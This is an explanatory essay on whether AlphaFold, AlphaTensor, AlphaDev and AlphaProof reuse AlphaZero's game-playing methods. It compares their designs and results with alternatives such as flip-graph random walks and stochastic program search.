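min( |xᵢ(k) − x*ᵢ(k)|, cap )

Here xᵢ(k) is the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, x*ᵢ(k) is the true position from the same viewpoint, and the cap stops a few large errors from dominating. Training begins with stretches of 256 amino acids. Even counting only one atom per amino acid, a single example yields 256 × 256 = 65,536 errors to learn from, compared with one result from a finished game of Go.

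The team also created training examples by self-distillation. They trained a first network on measured structures, used it to predict structures for about 356,000 other sequences, and kept its most confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank.

At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next-best entry. The measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. The typical error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences.

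### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 (2024), which DeepMind developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, changed AlphaFold's design without bringing it closer to AlphaGo. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper explains that most of AlphaFold 2's layers had turned out to be refining geometry rather than interpreting evolutionary data. The team therefore kept only a few layers for this data and used a simpler network, the Pairformer, for the rest, which improved the results. The final stage is a diffusion model, a type of network also used in image generators, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise in steps.

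### AlphaFold 2 against the eight ingredients

| Ingredient of AlphaZero | In AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Policy prior | None; the network outputs coordinates, not moves |
| Value estimate | No value network; a confidence score rates finished predictions |
| Search when acting | No tree; a fixed number of passes through the network |
| Search-made training targets | None; the extra targets are the network's own predictions |
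| Self-play | None |
| Exact simulator | None; an approximate physics model tidies the final structure |
| Automatic outcome reward | None; training needs the measured answer |
| No human data | The opposite; it depends on decades of laboratory work |

AlphaFold's confidence score resembles AlphaZero's value estimate, because both predict a result that the program cannot yet check. AlphaFold 2 ran five separately trained networks on each CASP14 target and kept the most confident prediction. AlphaFold uses its score only to choose among finished predictions, whereas AlphaZero uses its value estimate to guide the search.

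The physics model has an even smaller role. At the end, it removes impossible bond lengths and clashes between atoms, and Jumper and colleagues found that this did not make the structures more accurate by the standard measures.

### Is recycling a kind of search?

Recycling uses more computation to get a better answer, as search does. Jumper and colleagues tracked this process by training extra modules to produce the structure implied by each block. For one easy protein, the network found the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the structure repeatedly and needed almost the full depth of the network. They write that the network "searches" in such cases.

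AlphaFold 2 refines only one structure at a time, so unlike tree search it has no branches to return to and no step that compares alternatives. AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its search, whereas AlphaFold 2 trains every pass towards the same known structure and never uses a later pass as the target for an earlier one.

Recycling also has a different history. The 2021 paper relates it to methods in computer vision. Jumper recalls a practical motive. Hard proteins seemed to need more layers, but the processors had no memory left for them, so the team ran the same layers again. The idea was valuable. In the most damaging test he describes, removing both recycling and the structure module's special form of attention (the mechanism by which a network weighs how much each part of its input matters) lowered accuracy by perhaps 12 to 15 points on CASP's 100-point scale. That is up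 to half of the 30 points separating AlphaFold 2 from the first version. Jumper gave these figures from memory, and the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from recycling alone.

### Is self-distillation a kind of self-play?

In both self-distillation and self-play, a system produces some of its own training data. But in self-play the rules of the game determine who won, while nothing outside the network checks the structures AlphaFold predicts for its own training. If the first network predicted a wrong structure with high confidence, the mistake goes into the training set.

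Expert iteration is a closer match. The first network predicts each protein's structure from its full alignment. The second learns to reproduce that prediction from a thinner alignment and often only part of the chain. It therefore learns from a teacher with more information, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search. However, AlphaFold 2 does this for only one round, and the teacher's advantage comes from extra evidence and the removal of doubtful predictions rather than from search. The paper cites "noisy student" training, which came from image recognition, as the basis for this method.

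Self-distillation is also optional in AlphaFold. It improved accuracy considerably, but the same network reached high accuracy when trained on measured structures alone. AlphaZero, by contrast, would have no training data without self-play. Self-distillation is at most a weak case of a shared principle, and the work cited for it is on image recognition rather than Go.

### What Hassabis and Jumper claim

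Hassabis begins the scientific part of his 2026 anniversary post with AlphaFold, then says that DeepMind has applied AlphaGo's approach to "many other areas". The word "other" suggests that AlphaFold used the approach too. AlphaFold's published method doesn't support that reading, and his looser claim about AlphaFold doesn't depend on it.

Jumper was more careful. He told Williams, in *Inside DeepMind’s four-year mission to solve one of biology’s greatest challenges* (2020), that the two systems were "quite different" because a protein is not "an environment an algorithm interacts with". He also said that one could trace ideas between them, but the article does not identify those ideas. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues did not mention AlphaGo in *AlphaFold* (2025), their review of the system's first five years.

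Hassabis makes a better argument for a link in his conversation with Manyika. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and proteins have even more possible shapes. He argues that in both cases a network does an enormous amount of computation in advance and compresses what it learns, so that afterwards the system considers only plausible answers. This similarity is real and specific, since traditional physics simulations of folding lack it. His argument also fits the MuZero results, in which a trained network often played well with little or no search.

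Even so, AlphaFold 2 resembles only half of AlphaGo. AlphaGo's network narrowed the choices and a search picked among them, while AlphaFold 2's network produces the answer directly. It most resembles the first stage of the 2016 program, the policy network that learned to predict human moves. That stage used supervised learning, which image recognition had made famous years before, and the first AlphaFold took its network from image recognition. The principle therefore predates AlphaGo, though AlphaGo may have persuaded Hassabis that it would work on proteins.

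### What passed through the company

Shared staff are the easiest link to document. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, is one of 34 co-authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper, though authorship alone doesn't show what he contributed. Jumper, who took charge of AlphaFold after the 2018 competition, had trained in physics and chemistry and worked on protein simulation before joining DeepMind in 2017.

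Computing power mattered less to AlphaFold than DeepMind's reputation might suggest. Its main training run used 128 processor cores for about 11 days, while AlphaZero's practice games had occupied thousands of older processors. Those figures exclude years of unsuccessful experiments, which needed an owner willing to pay for them. Kahn reports that DeepMind lost £470 million in 2018. Google was that owner, but it had bought DeepMind in 2014, after the company's success with Atari games and before AlphaGo existed.

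DeepMind's preference for problems with a clear score also looks like a habit from games. Hassabis says he looks for a vast space of possibilities, enough data or a simulator, and an objective that a program can measure. Protein folding had a database of known structures and a competition, CASP, that scored predictions. But CASP was already 22 years old when DeepMind started working on protein folding, and every other entrant was pursuing the same score.

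AlphaGo seems to have influenced AlphaFold most by giving Hassabis confidence. During the 2016 match, a film crew recorded him telling Silver as they walked through Seoul, "I thought we could do that before, but now we definitely can do it." He meant protein folding, which had been on his list of suitable problems since the 1990s. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he says that the project began roughly the day after the team came home. He also recalls that for six months to a year after the restart, the new AlphaFold performed much worse than the old one, and that he persisted because he had seen earlier game projects recover from similar slumps. This account of how AlphaGo affected a decision is plausible, but Hassabis made the decision himself and was recalling it years after it had succeeded.

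Results from outside DeepMind limit how much the company's history can explain. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, judged in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the 2018 system was impressive but within the usual expectations of academic progress. The much larger advance came from the redesign. After DeepMind presented it at CASP14, academic researchers built RoseTTAFold on related ideas. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021) reports that RoseTTAFold's accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's. But its builders already knew that the problem could be solved, and roughly how, which DeepMind's team had not known during its worst year.

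## Did AlphaTensor and AlphaDev need game-playing methods to find better algorithms?

Unlike AlphaFold, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev use AlphaZero's algorithm. DeepMind turned matrix multiplication and the sorting of short lists into single-player games, and trained a network with tree search to play them. Both systems improved on published methods that nobody had bettered for years. Other researchers have since worked on the same two problems without AlphaZero's method, and in some cases without any machine learning, so their results can show whether AlphaZero's method was necessary.

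### A multiplication method as a sum of terms

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The method taught in school for multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B computes each entry of the answer C by adding two products, for example c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. C has four entries, so this takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough if one multiplies sums and differences of entries and then combines the results.

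Saving one multiplication compounds as matrices grow, because Strassen's method works on blocks as well as on single numbers. A large matrix can be cut into four blocks, so each doubling of the size increases the number of multiplications sevenfold instead of eightfold. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices, which are ten doublings up from single numbers, takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. The method needs more additions, but adding large blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them.

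A 4×4×4 array of numbers, called a tensor, can represent the multiplication of two 2×2 matrices, A and B, to give a third, C. One axis lists the four entries of A, another those of B and the third those of C. Each cell therefore corresponds to one entry from each matrix. It contains 1 if the product of its entries from A and B is one of the terms added to get its entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells contain a 1.

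A single multiplication corresponds to an array of the same size with a very simple structure, called a rank-one term and written u ⊗ v ⊗ w. The list u gives the amount of each entry of A that goes into the first factor, and v does the same for B and the second factor. The list w records which entries of C receive the product, and with what sign. Each cell of the term is the product of one number from each list. A method that uses R multiplications is then a set of R terms that add up to the tensor T:

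T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + u₂ ⊗ v₂ ⊗ w₂ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

Finding a better method means finding a shorter sum, and no one knows an efficient general way to do this. Even for 3×3 matrices, mathematicians know only that the minimum number of terms is at least 19 and at most 23.

### Playing TensorGame

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for a short sum into a game called TensorGame. The game starts with the array T. On each move the player chooses three lists u, v and w, the program subtracts their term from the array, and the player receives a reward of −1. The game stops when every cell is zero. The subtracted terms then add up to T, so they give a correct multiplication method that needs no separate proof. A player who runs out of moves receives an extra penalty, based on an estimate of how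 many more terms the remaining array would need.

In the game for 2×2 matrices, the standard school method takes eight moves and Strassen's method takes seven. The table shows the number of non-zero cells left after each move.

| Move | School method | Cells left | Strassen's method | Cells left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁₁b₁₁ | 7 | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 12 |
| 2 | a₁₂b₂₁ | 6 | (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | 12 |
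| 3 | a₁₁b₁₂ | 5 | a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 12 |
| 4 | a₁₂b₂₂ | 4 | a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 10 |
| 5 | a₂₁b₁₁ | 3 | (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | 8 |
| 6 | a₂₂b₂₁ | 2 | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 4 |
| 7 | a₂₁b₁₂ | 1 | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | 0 |
| 8 | a₂₂b₂₂ | 0 | | |

The school method clears one cell per move. Strassen's first product goes into both c₁₁ and c₂₂, which changes eight cells. Two of these changes remove a 1 that needed to be cleared, and the other six put a −1 where there was a 0. After five moves, the array has as many non-zero cells as at the start, even though only two moves remain. A player who only tried to clear cells would never choose this route. TensorGame therefore needs an estimate of the remaining moves that isn't based only on the number of non-zero cells, which is what a value network is meant to provide.

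### What DeepMind added to AlphaZero

AlphaTensor directly reuses game-playing methods. Its tree search chooses moves with AlphaZero's formula, apart from small changes, and its policy network learns to match the share of visits the search gave each move. Subtraction simulates each move exactly, and the number of moves provides an automatic score. Of the eight ingredients, only an opponent is plainly missing. TensorGame has one player, and the reward doesn't depend on how well earlier versions played, although Fawzi and colleagues call the practice games self-play.

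A plain copy of AlphaZero would have struggled, however. The team made four main additions.

- **Sampled actions.** For most sizes of interest, TensorGame has more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn. The policy network therefore gives the search only a sample of moves, and writes out each one piece by piece, as a language model writes text.
- **Synthetic demonstrations.** Splitting a tensor into terms is hard, but adding terms together is trivial. The team generated five million random sets of terms, added up each set, and trained the network to recover the terms from the total.
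- **Change of basis.** The same multiplication task can be written as many different tensors, all of which need the same number of terms. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 of these versions in parallel. A short solution to any one of them can be converted back into an ordinary multiplication method.
- **A special network.** The network is a transformer adapted to three-dimensional arrays, and it ignores the order of rows and columns, which has no effect on the number of terms.

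AlphaTensor also evaluates positions optimistically. Its value network predicts a range of possible results, and the search uses the average of the best quarter. This optimism suits TensorGame because there is no opponent to exploit it, as there would be in chess, and because one excellent game is worth more than a good average.

Fawzi and colleagues report that these additions substantially improved on a plain AlphaZero agent. They also found that training on both the synthetic examples and the real game worked much better than training on either alone, even though random tensors have different properties from the tensors AlphaTensor was meant to decompose. So AlphaTensor used no human examples, but part of its skill came from supervised learning. These comparisons show that AlphaZero alone was not sufficient, but they don't show that it was necessary, because they all start from it.

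In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor multiplied a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 multiplications, where the previous best was 80. Its most famous result was for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, which nobody had beaten until AlphaTensor found a way to use 47. A single agent learned all sizes up to 5×5, and the team combined its solutions to improve more than 70 records for larger matrices. Training took about a week, on 64 processor cores for the network and 1,600 programs that played the games.

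### Random walks through correct methods

AlphaTensor's paper appeared in *Nature* on 5 October 2022. Later that month, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer responded with *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵* (2022), which presented a different way to multiply 4×4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications. They also cut AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 multiplications to 95.

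They explained their technique two months later. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, start with a complete, correct method and change it a little at a time. Suppose that one multiplication computes a·b and adds it to the output c, and another computes a·b′ and adds it to c′. The two share the factor a. A "flip" replaces the first product with a·(b + b′), which still goes to c. The second product stays a·b′, but the method now subtracts it from c as well as adding it to c′. Both outputs are the same as before:

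- c receives a·(b + b′) − a·b′ = a·b
- c′ receives a·b′

A flip keeps the number of multiplications the same but changes which factors the terms share, which occasionally makes a "reduction" possible. For example, if a·b and a·b′ both contribute only to c, the single product a·(b + b′) can replace them. The flip graph is the network of all correct methods, with two methods linked when a flip or reduction turns one into the other. The school method for 2×2 matrices is eight steps from Strassen's in this graph.

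The search is a random walk. The program makes random flips until it finds a reduction, takes it, and continues. It uses no neural network, search tree, or estimate of how promising a method is. An implementation in C could take 100 million steps within minutes, using almost no memory. For 3×3 matrices, more than 95% of walks limited to ten million steps went from the school method's 27 multiplications down to 23, the record since 1976, but none reached 22. For larger matrices, the researchers kept a pool of 20,000 methods with the same number of multiplications and ran walks from these until they had 20,000 methods with one fewer.

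They searched in arithmetic modulo 2, where there are fewer possible factors, so more are shared. They then used a standard algebraic technique to try to extend each result to ordinary numbers. The table compares their results with AlphaTensor's.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Kauers and Moosbauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
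| 4×4 by 4×5 | Ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

The random walks matched or beat AlphaTensor at every size up to 5×5. Kauers and Moosbauer also used them to collect more than 100,000 methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, and none could be extended even to arithmetic modulo 4. The saving seems to be specific to arithmetic modulo 2, which limits its practical use.

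Kauers and Moosbauer do not give a total for all their runs, so the difference in computing is harder to state exactly. But a method whose basic unit is a few minutes of a small C program plainly needs far less computation than one that takes a week on more than a thousand specialised processors.

### Did the random walks depend on AlphaTensor?

The strongest point in AlphaTensor's favour is its result for 5×5 matrices modulo 2. Flip-graph walks starting from the school method got down only to 97 multiplications. The mathematicians reached 95 with a walk that started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication algorithm and took seconds. AlphaTensor had found a part of the flip graph that the walks from the school method had not reached.

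AlphaTensor also came first. For 53 years nobody had published a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications in any arithmetic, and a researcher who knows that 47 is possible has a good reason to keep a search running. It is hard to measure how much this helped. Kauers was already working on the problem, and he, Marijn Heule and Martina Seidl had used logic solvers to find more than 17,000 new methods for 3×3 matrices. Without AlphaTensor, random walks might have reached 47 a year or two later, or nobody might have thought to try them on 4×4 matrices.

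AlphaTensor came first, but that does not show that its game-playing methods were necessary. The schemes with 47 multiplications for 4×4, 76 for 4×5 by 5×5 and 60 for 4×4 by 4×5 all came from walks that started at the school method and used nothing from AlphaTensor's solutions. Fawzi and colleagues had written that, to their knowledge, no earlier approach could handle 4×4 matrices at all, because the number of possible moves is 10¹⁰ times larger than for 3×3. That was a fair description of the methods they knew, but the difficulty comes from building a solution from nothing, one term at a time, and a walk that begins with a correct solution never has to choose among those moves.

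Later work weakened the argument from the 5×5 case too. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) report in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* that Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added "plus" steps to the technique in 2024. These steps temporarily lengthen a method so that the search can escape from a dead end, and adding them improved the 5×5 record again. Medley and colleagues also proved that in arithmetic modulo 2, flips and plus steps are enough to get from any correct method to any other. A search that starts from the school method can therefore reach any record in principle, although the proof doesn't limit how many steps it might take.

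### The records up to 2026

Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the walk to methods with certain symmetries, which makes the graph much smaller but rules out every asymmetric solution. In *Flip graphs with symmetry and new matrix multiplication schemes* (2025), they reduced 5×5 matrices to 93 multiplications and 6×6 to 153, in any arithmetic. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) then let walks move between matrix sizes, so a good method for one size can serve as a starting point for another.

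In September 2026, Medley and colleagues reported a method for multiplying 7×7 matrices modulo 2 with 245 multiplications, three fewer than the previous record. Their program is a flip-graph search that uses no learning. It takes over a billion steps a second on one Nvidia H200, a processor normally used for AI, and is about 380 times as fast as the previous such program on this size. They state that flip-graph search produced the standing records modulo 2 for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices. For 4×4, the best count is still 47, which AlphaTensor reached first.

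In ordinary arithmetic, the 4×4 record stayed at 49 until 2025, when another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, reached 48.

### AlphaDev and AssemblyGame

AlphaDev applied AlphaZero to computer programs. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it to look for better ways to sort lists of three, four or five numbers. Programs that sort long lists break them into short ones and call a short-list routine repeatedly, so small savings can add up.

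The team worked with assembly instructions, a processor's elementary operations, such as copying a number from one place to another or comparing two numbers. In AssemblyGame, each move adds one instruction to the end of a program. The player sees the program so far and what the processor's memory would contain after running it on a set of test lists. The reward depends on correctness and speed. To assess correctness, the system compares the program's output on the tests with the properly sorted lists. For speed, it either penalises each extra instruction or measures the program's running time (latency) on real machines.

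In AlphaDev's game, one wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise complete program, and measuring latency is slow and noisy. AlphaDev's network therefore has two value outputs, one for predicting correctness and one for predicting latency. The search relies on these predictions, and the system had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Mankowitz and colleagues report that two outputs worked substantially better than one when the goal was real speed. The rest of the method is AlphaZero's, again without an opponent. Training took at most two days, with up to 16 processor cores for the network and 512 programs playing the game.

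AlphaDev found a program for sorting three numbers that had 17 instructions, while the best human-designed one had 18. Its program for four numbers matched the human one at 28 instructions, and its program for five had 42 instead of 46.

The saving for three numbers came from what the paper calls the swap move. The human program first compares B and C and swaps them if they are out of order. It then computes the smallest number as min(A, B, C). But B is already no larger than C, so min(A, B) gives the same answer and the program can drop an instruction. If the list is 4, 7, 2, the first step turns it into 4, 2, 7, and the smaller of 4 and 2 is the smallest of all three. The people who optimised these routines had missed this shortcut.

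AlphaDev also produced routines that accept lists of varying length. These need branches, where the program takes different paths depending on the input. When trained on measured latency, AlphaDev produced routines that took about 4 to 6% less time than the human versions. For four numbers, its program sorts the first three and then uses a simplified routine to insert the fourth, which is a different plan from the human one.

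DeepMind's engineers translated the routines for three, four and five numbers into C++, and the LLVM project added them to its widely used standard library. They sped up sorting by up to 70% for lists of five numbers and by about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. The 70% overstates what reinforcement learning discovered. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the speed-up both to the swap move and to the new code's lack of branches, but the human programs that AlphaDev had to beat had no branches either. For five numbers, DeepMind used a version with 43 instructions instead of 42 because it led to more efficient C++.

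### Sorting without AlphaZero

Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a leading form of stochastic search, which they adapted for the test. Stochastic search makes random changes to a program, such as swapping two instructions, and usually keeps a change that improves the score. Their version had the same instructions and correctness test as AlphaDev, and at least as much computing time. They ran it both from an empty program and from a good human one.

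| Task | Stochastic search from nothing | Stochastic search from a human program |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of exactly 3, 4 or 5 numbers | Failed to find the shortest programs | Matched AlphaDev's lengths with less computing |
| Lists of varying length | Found no solution | Found correct programs, but slower than AlphaDev's |

AlphaDev also examined far fewer programs, at most 12 million in any task, compared with up to 31 trillion for the stochastic search.

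The comparison strongly favours AlphaDev at discovering sorting routines from scratch. But the aim was to find better algorithms, and someone trying to improve a sorting routine already has one to start from. Starting from the existing routine, random changes were enough to reach the widely reported lengths of 17 and 42 instructions. AlphaDev's remaining advantage is in routines with branches, where the shortest program is often not the fastest. Timing every changed program in the stochastic search would have taken too long, so the researchers used it to look for short programs and timed them only afterwards. AlphaDev solved this problem by predicting latency, but the experiment doesn't show whether random changes guided by a similar prediction would have done as well.

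Exhaustive search is another alternative. Mankowitz and colleagues used it to check that no program for sorting three numbers is shorter than 17 instructions. The search covered about 10³² programs and took more than three days even with shortcuts, and they judged it infeasible for four numbers. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2025), Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack returned to enumeration with better ways to discard unpromising programs early, and found programs for more than three numbers without any learning.

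The claim about 17 instructions does not hold as written. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents a 14-instruction program for sorting three numbers that uses a loop, and a 15-instruction program with no branches. Both break the rules of AssemblyGame. AlphaDev could read and write each memory location only once, whereas Neri's loop uses the same one repeatedly. His second program does arithmetic on the results of the comparisons and looks up each number's place in a small table. DeepMind's proof may well hold for the limited set of instructions that AlphaDev used. A search can find only programs built from the moves its designers allow, and AlphaDev's designers had excluded these shorter programs before training began.

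Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compilers turn into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In his tests, AlphaDev's program took between 6% and 29% longer than his, depending on the compiler and processor. He thinks it very likely that someone had written the same code before. His tests cover only sorting three numbers and differ from DeepMind's, so they do not overturn AlphaDev's results for varying lengths. But they show that for the best-known example, an ordinary programmer's version could be faster than the one AlphaDev found by playing a game.

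### Language models that propose programs

DeepMind has since changed its approach. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), starts with a language model trained on human-written code. It prompts the model with a few of the best programs found so far, and the model writes a new one. An evaluator runs and scores the new program, and high-scoring programs join the pool that supplies the next prompts. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set with 512 points; the previous record was 496.

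AlphaEvolve extends this to longer programs and stronger language models. To find its 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices, it rewrote a program that uses numerical optimisation to search for short sums of terms, and the improved program found the method without playing TensorGame. The method works for ordinary numbers but uses complex numbers in its intermediate steps. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) cites a method by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic that also takes 48 multiplications but avoids complex numbers.

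Of the eight ingredients, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve clearly keep one, the automatic score. Their language model has a role similar to that of a policy network, but its suggestions come from human code, and neither system trains it on what the search discovers. Neither uses a value network or Monte Carlo tree search. Both keep the best candidates and vary them, as evolutionary algorithms did decades before AlphaGo. The more direct link is that Matej Balog, Alexander Novikov, Francisco Ruiz and Pushmeet Kohli worked on AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. They knew what AlphaZero could do for matrix multiplication, but chose a different method when they returned to the problem.

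AlphaZero's advantage was generality. Flip graphs work because simple algebra can turn one correct method of matrix multiplication into another, and they can't be applied to sorting routines. AlphaZero's loop needs only rules and a score, so DeepMind could use it for both problems and change the goal by changing the reward. When Fawzi and colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed on particular processors, it found methods for very large matrices that ran faster than Strassen's, even though they used the same number of multiplications and more additions. The random walks of Kauers and Moosbauer can search only for methods with fewer multiplications. However, an evaluator in AlphaEvolve can measure running time just as easily, and its language model has knowledge of existing programs that AlphaDev lacked. For problems like these, AlphaZero's remaining advantage is that it can start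 when no one has yet written a program worth improving.

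## How did AlphaProof turn theorem proving into a game?

A program trying to prove a conjecture has no correct proof to start from and improve, so the random walks that matched AlphaTensor's results have no obvious counterpart in theorem proving. AlphaProof, which DeepMind presented in July 2024, builds a proof from scratch, one step at a time. DeepMind's descriptions mostly support Hassabis's claim that it directly reuses AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Within a year, however, DeepMind and OpenAI had both reported higher scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, using language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

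### Goals as positions, tactics as moves

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. Lean's users share a library called Mathlib. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which presents an open prover modelled on AlphaProof, reports that Mathlib contains more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs.

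Proving a theorem in Lean usually means working backwards from the claim. Lean displays an open goal, a statement that still needs a proof, along with the available assumptions. The user enters a tactic, a command that either closes the goal or replaces it with new ones. The proof is complete when no open goals remain.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example about whole numbers: if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. The proof uses induction, which shows that the claim holds for k = 0, and that it holds for k + 1 whenever it holds for k.

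1. The induction tactic replaces the theorem with two goals. Goal A is n + 0 ≤ m + 0. Goal B is n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, with n + k ≤ m + k as an extra assumption.
2. The original assumption, n ≤ m, closes goal A.
3. By a theorem in the library, a + 1 ≤ b + 1 holds exactly when a ≤ b. Applying it turns goal B into n + k ≤ m + k.
4. This is the extra assumption, which closes goal B.

AlphaProof treats the open goals as the position and the tactics as the moves. Lean computes the position after each move, rejects illegal moves and detects when the proof is finished. It therefore provides an exact simulator and an automatic reward, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero.

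### Proving every part

A chess move leads to one new position, but the induction tactic led to two goals, and the proof needs both. At each goal, the prover needs only one tactic that works, but it must then prove every goal that this tactic creates.

This changes how a program should evaluate a move. Suppose that tactic X splits a goal in two, and the value network gives the program a 90% chance of proving one part and a 30% chance of proving the other. Tactic Y leaves a single goal with a 50% chance. Averaging would favour X, at 60%. HyperTree Proof Search, which Lample and colleagues developed at Meta, multiplies the chances instead:

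value of a tactic = v(goal 1) × v(goal 2) × …

X is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and Y is clearly better. For simplicity, the team assumed the chances are independent, so they can be multiplied.

AlphaProof gives a branch the value of its hardest goal, which fits the way it scores proofs. In Kripner and Straka's prover, whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, a proof earns a reward of −d, where d is the number of tactics on its longest path. The induction example uses four tactics, but its longest path has three (steps 1, 3 and 4), so the reward is −3. A shorter proof of goal A wouldn't change the reward. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof also works on the hardest-looking goal first. That way, it spends no time on the easier goals if the hardest-looking one has no proof.

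Lample and colleagues point out that two-player games are structured much like proofs. A player picks the best move and the opponent picks the reply that is worst for that player, much as the hardest goal decides whether a proof succeeds. But AlphaZero can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies, while a prover has to prove every goal. HyperTree Proof Search therefore follows all the goals of a chosen tactic at once, so each simulation explores a partial proof instead of a single line of play.

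They describe two other difficulties. A goal has infinitely many possible tactics, whereas a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so a language model has to propose a sample of tactics. If every one fails, the program learns nothing about where to look next. Mistakes also do more harm than in chess, where a weak move often leaves a playable position worth exploring. A bad tactic often creates an unprovable goal, and the search may spend much of its time there.

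AlphaProof does have one advantage over a chess program: it can take moves back. AlphaZero has to commit to a move after each search, whereas AlphaProof runs one search per theorem and needs only one complete proof somewhere in the tree. Kripner and Straka explain that AlphaProof can therefore keep sampling new tactics at goals it has already visited, in case the first sample missed one that works.

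Lample and colleagues' results give some idea of how much search and training each contribute. They tested their system on theorems in Metamath, another proof language. With the new search, a network trained only on existing proofs proved 65.4% of the theorems, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f, the previous best system. The network then kept attempting the unproved theorems and learning from its own searches, which raised the figure to 82.6%. This gain of about 17 points was nearly twice the earlier lead over GPT-f, and the new search may account for only part of that lead. Hamrick and colleagues found a similar pattern in MuZero, where search mattered most during training.

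### Where the training problems came from

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pretrained language model combined with the AlphaZero algorithm. The language model is the policy network, which proposes tactics. AlphaProof couldn't have started from random play the way AlphaZero did, because random text is almost never a valid tactic.

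AlphaZero could keep practising from the opening position of chess, but a prover needs a large supply of theorems, and people had written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from English into Lean. Thomas Hubert, who helped lead the project, gave the number of problems as one million in a press briefing covered by Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the later *Nature* paper, reports 80 million formal statements. If both figures describe the same collection, the model wrote about 80 Lean versions of each problem on average.

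A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, even if the mistake has made it false. As long as it is a valid Lean statement, AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove it, and Lean can check the result.

Each verified proof becomes training data for the network that guides later searches. This is expert iteration, but AlphaProof's network seems to learn from fewer of its searches than AlphaZero's, which learned from the share of search visits each move received, even in games it lost. Google DeepMind mentions only verified proofs as training data for AlphaProof's language model, and Kripner and Straka's prover also stores only successful proofs. A policy trained only on successful proofs learns nothing from problems the search fails to solve.

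### Variants in place of an opponent

Self-play avoids this difficulty in Go because a program at any skill level wins about half its games against an equal opponent. A fixed list of theorems doesn't adjust to the program's skill. If a thousand attempts at an Olympiad problem all fail, the program has no proof to learn from, and another thousand attempts may not produce one.

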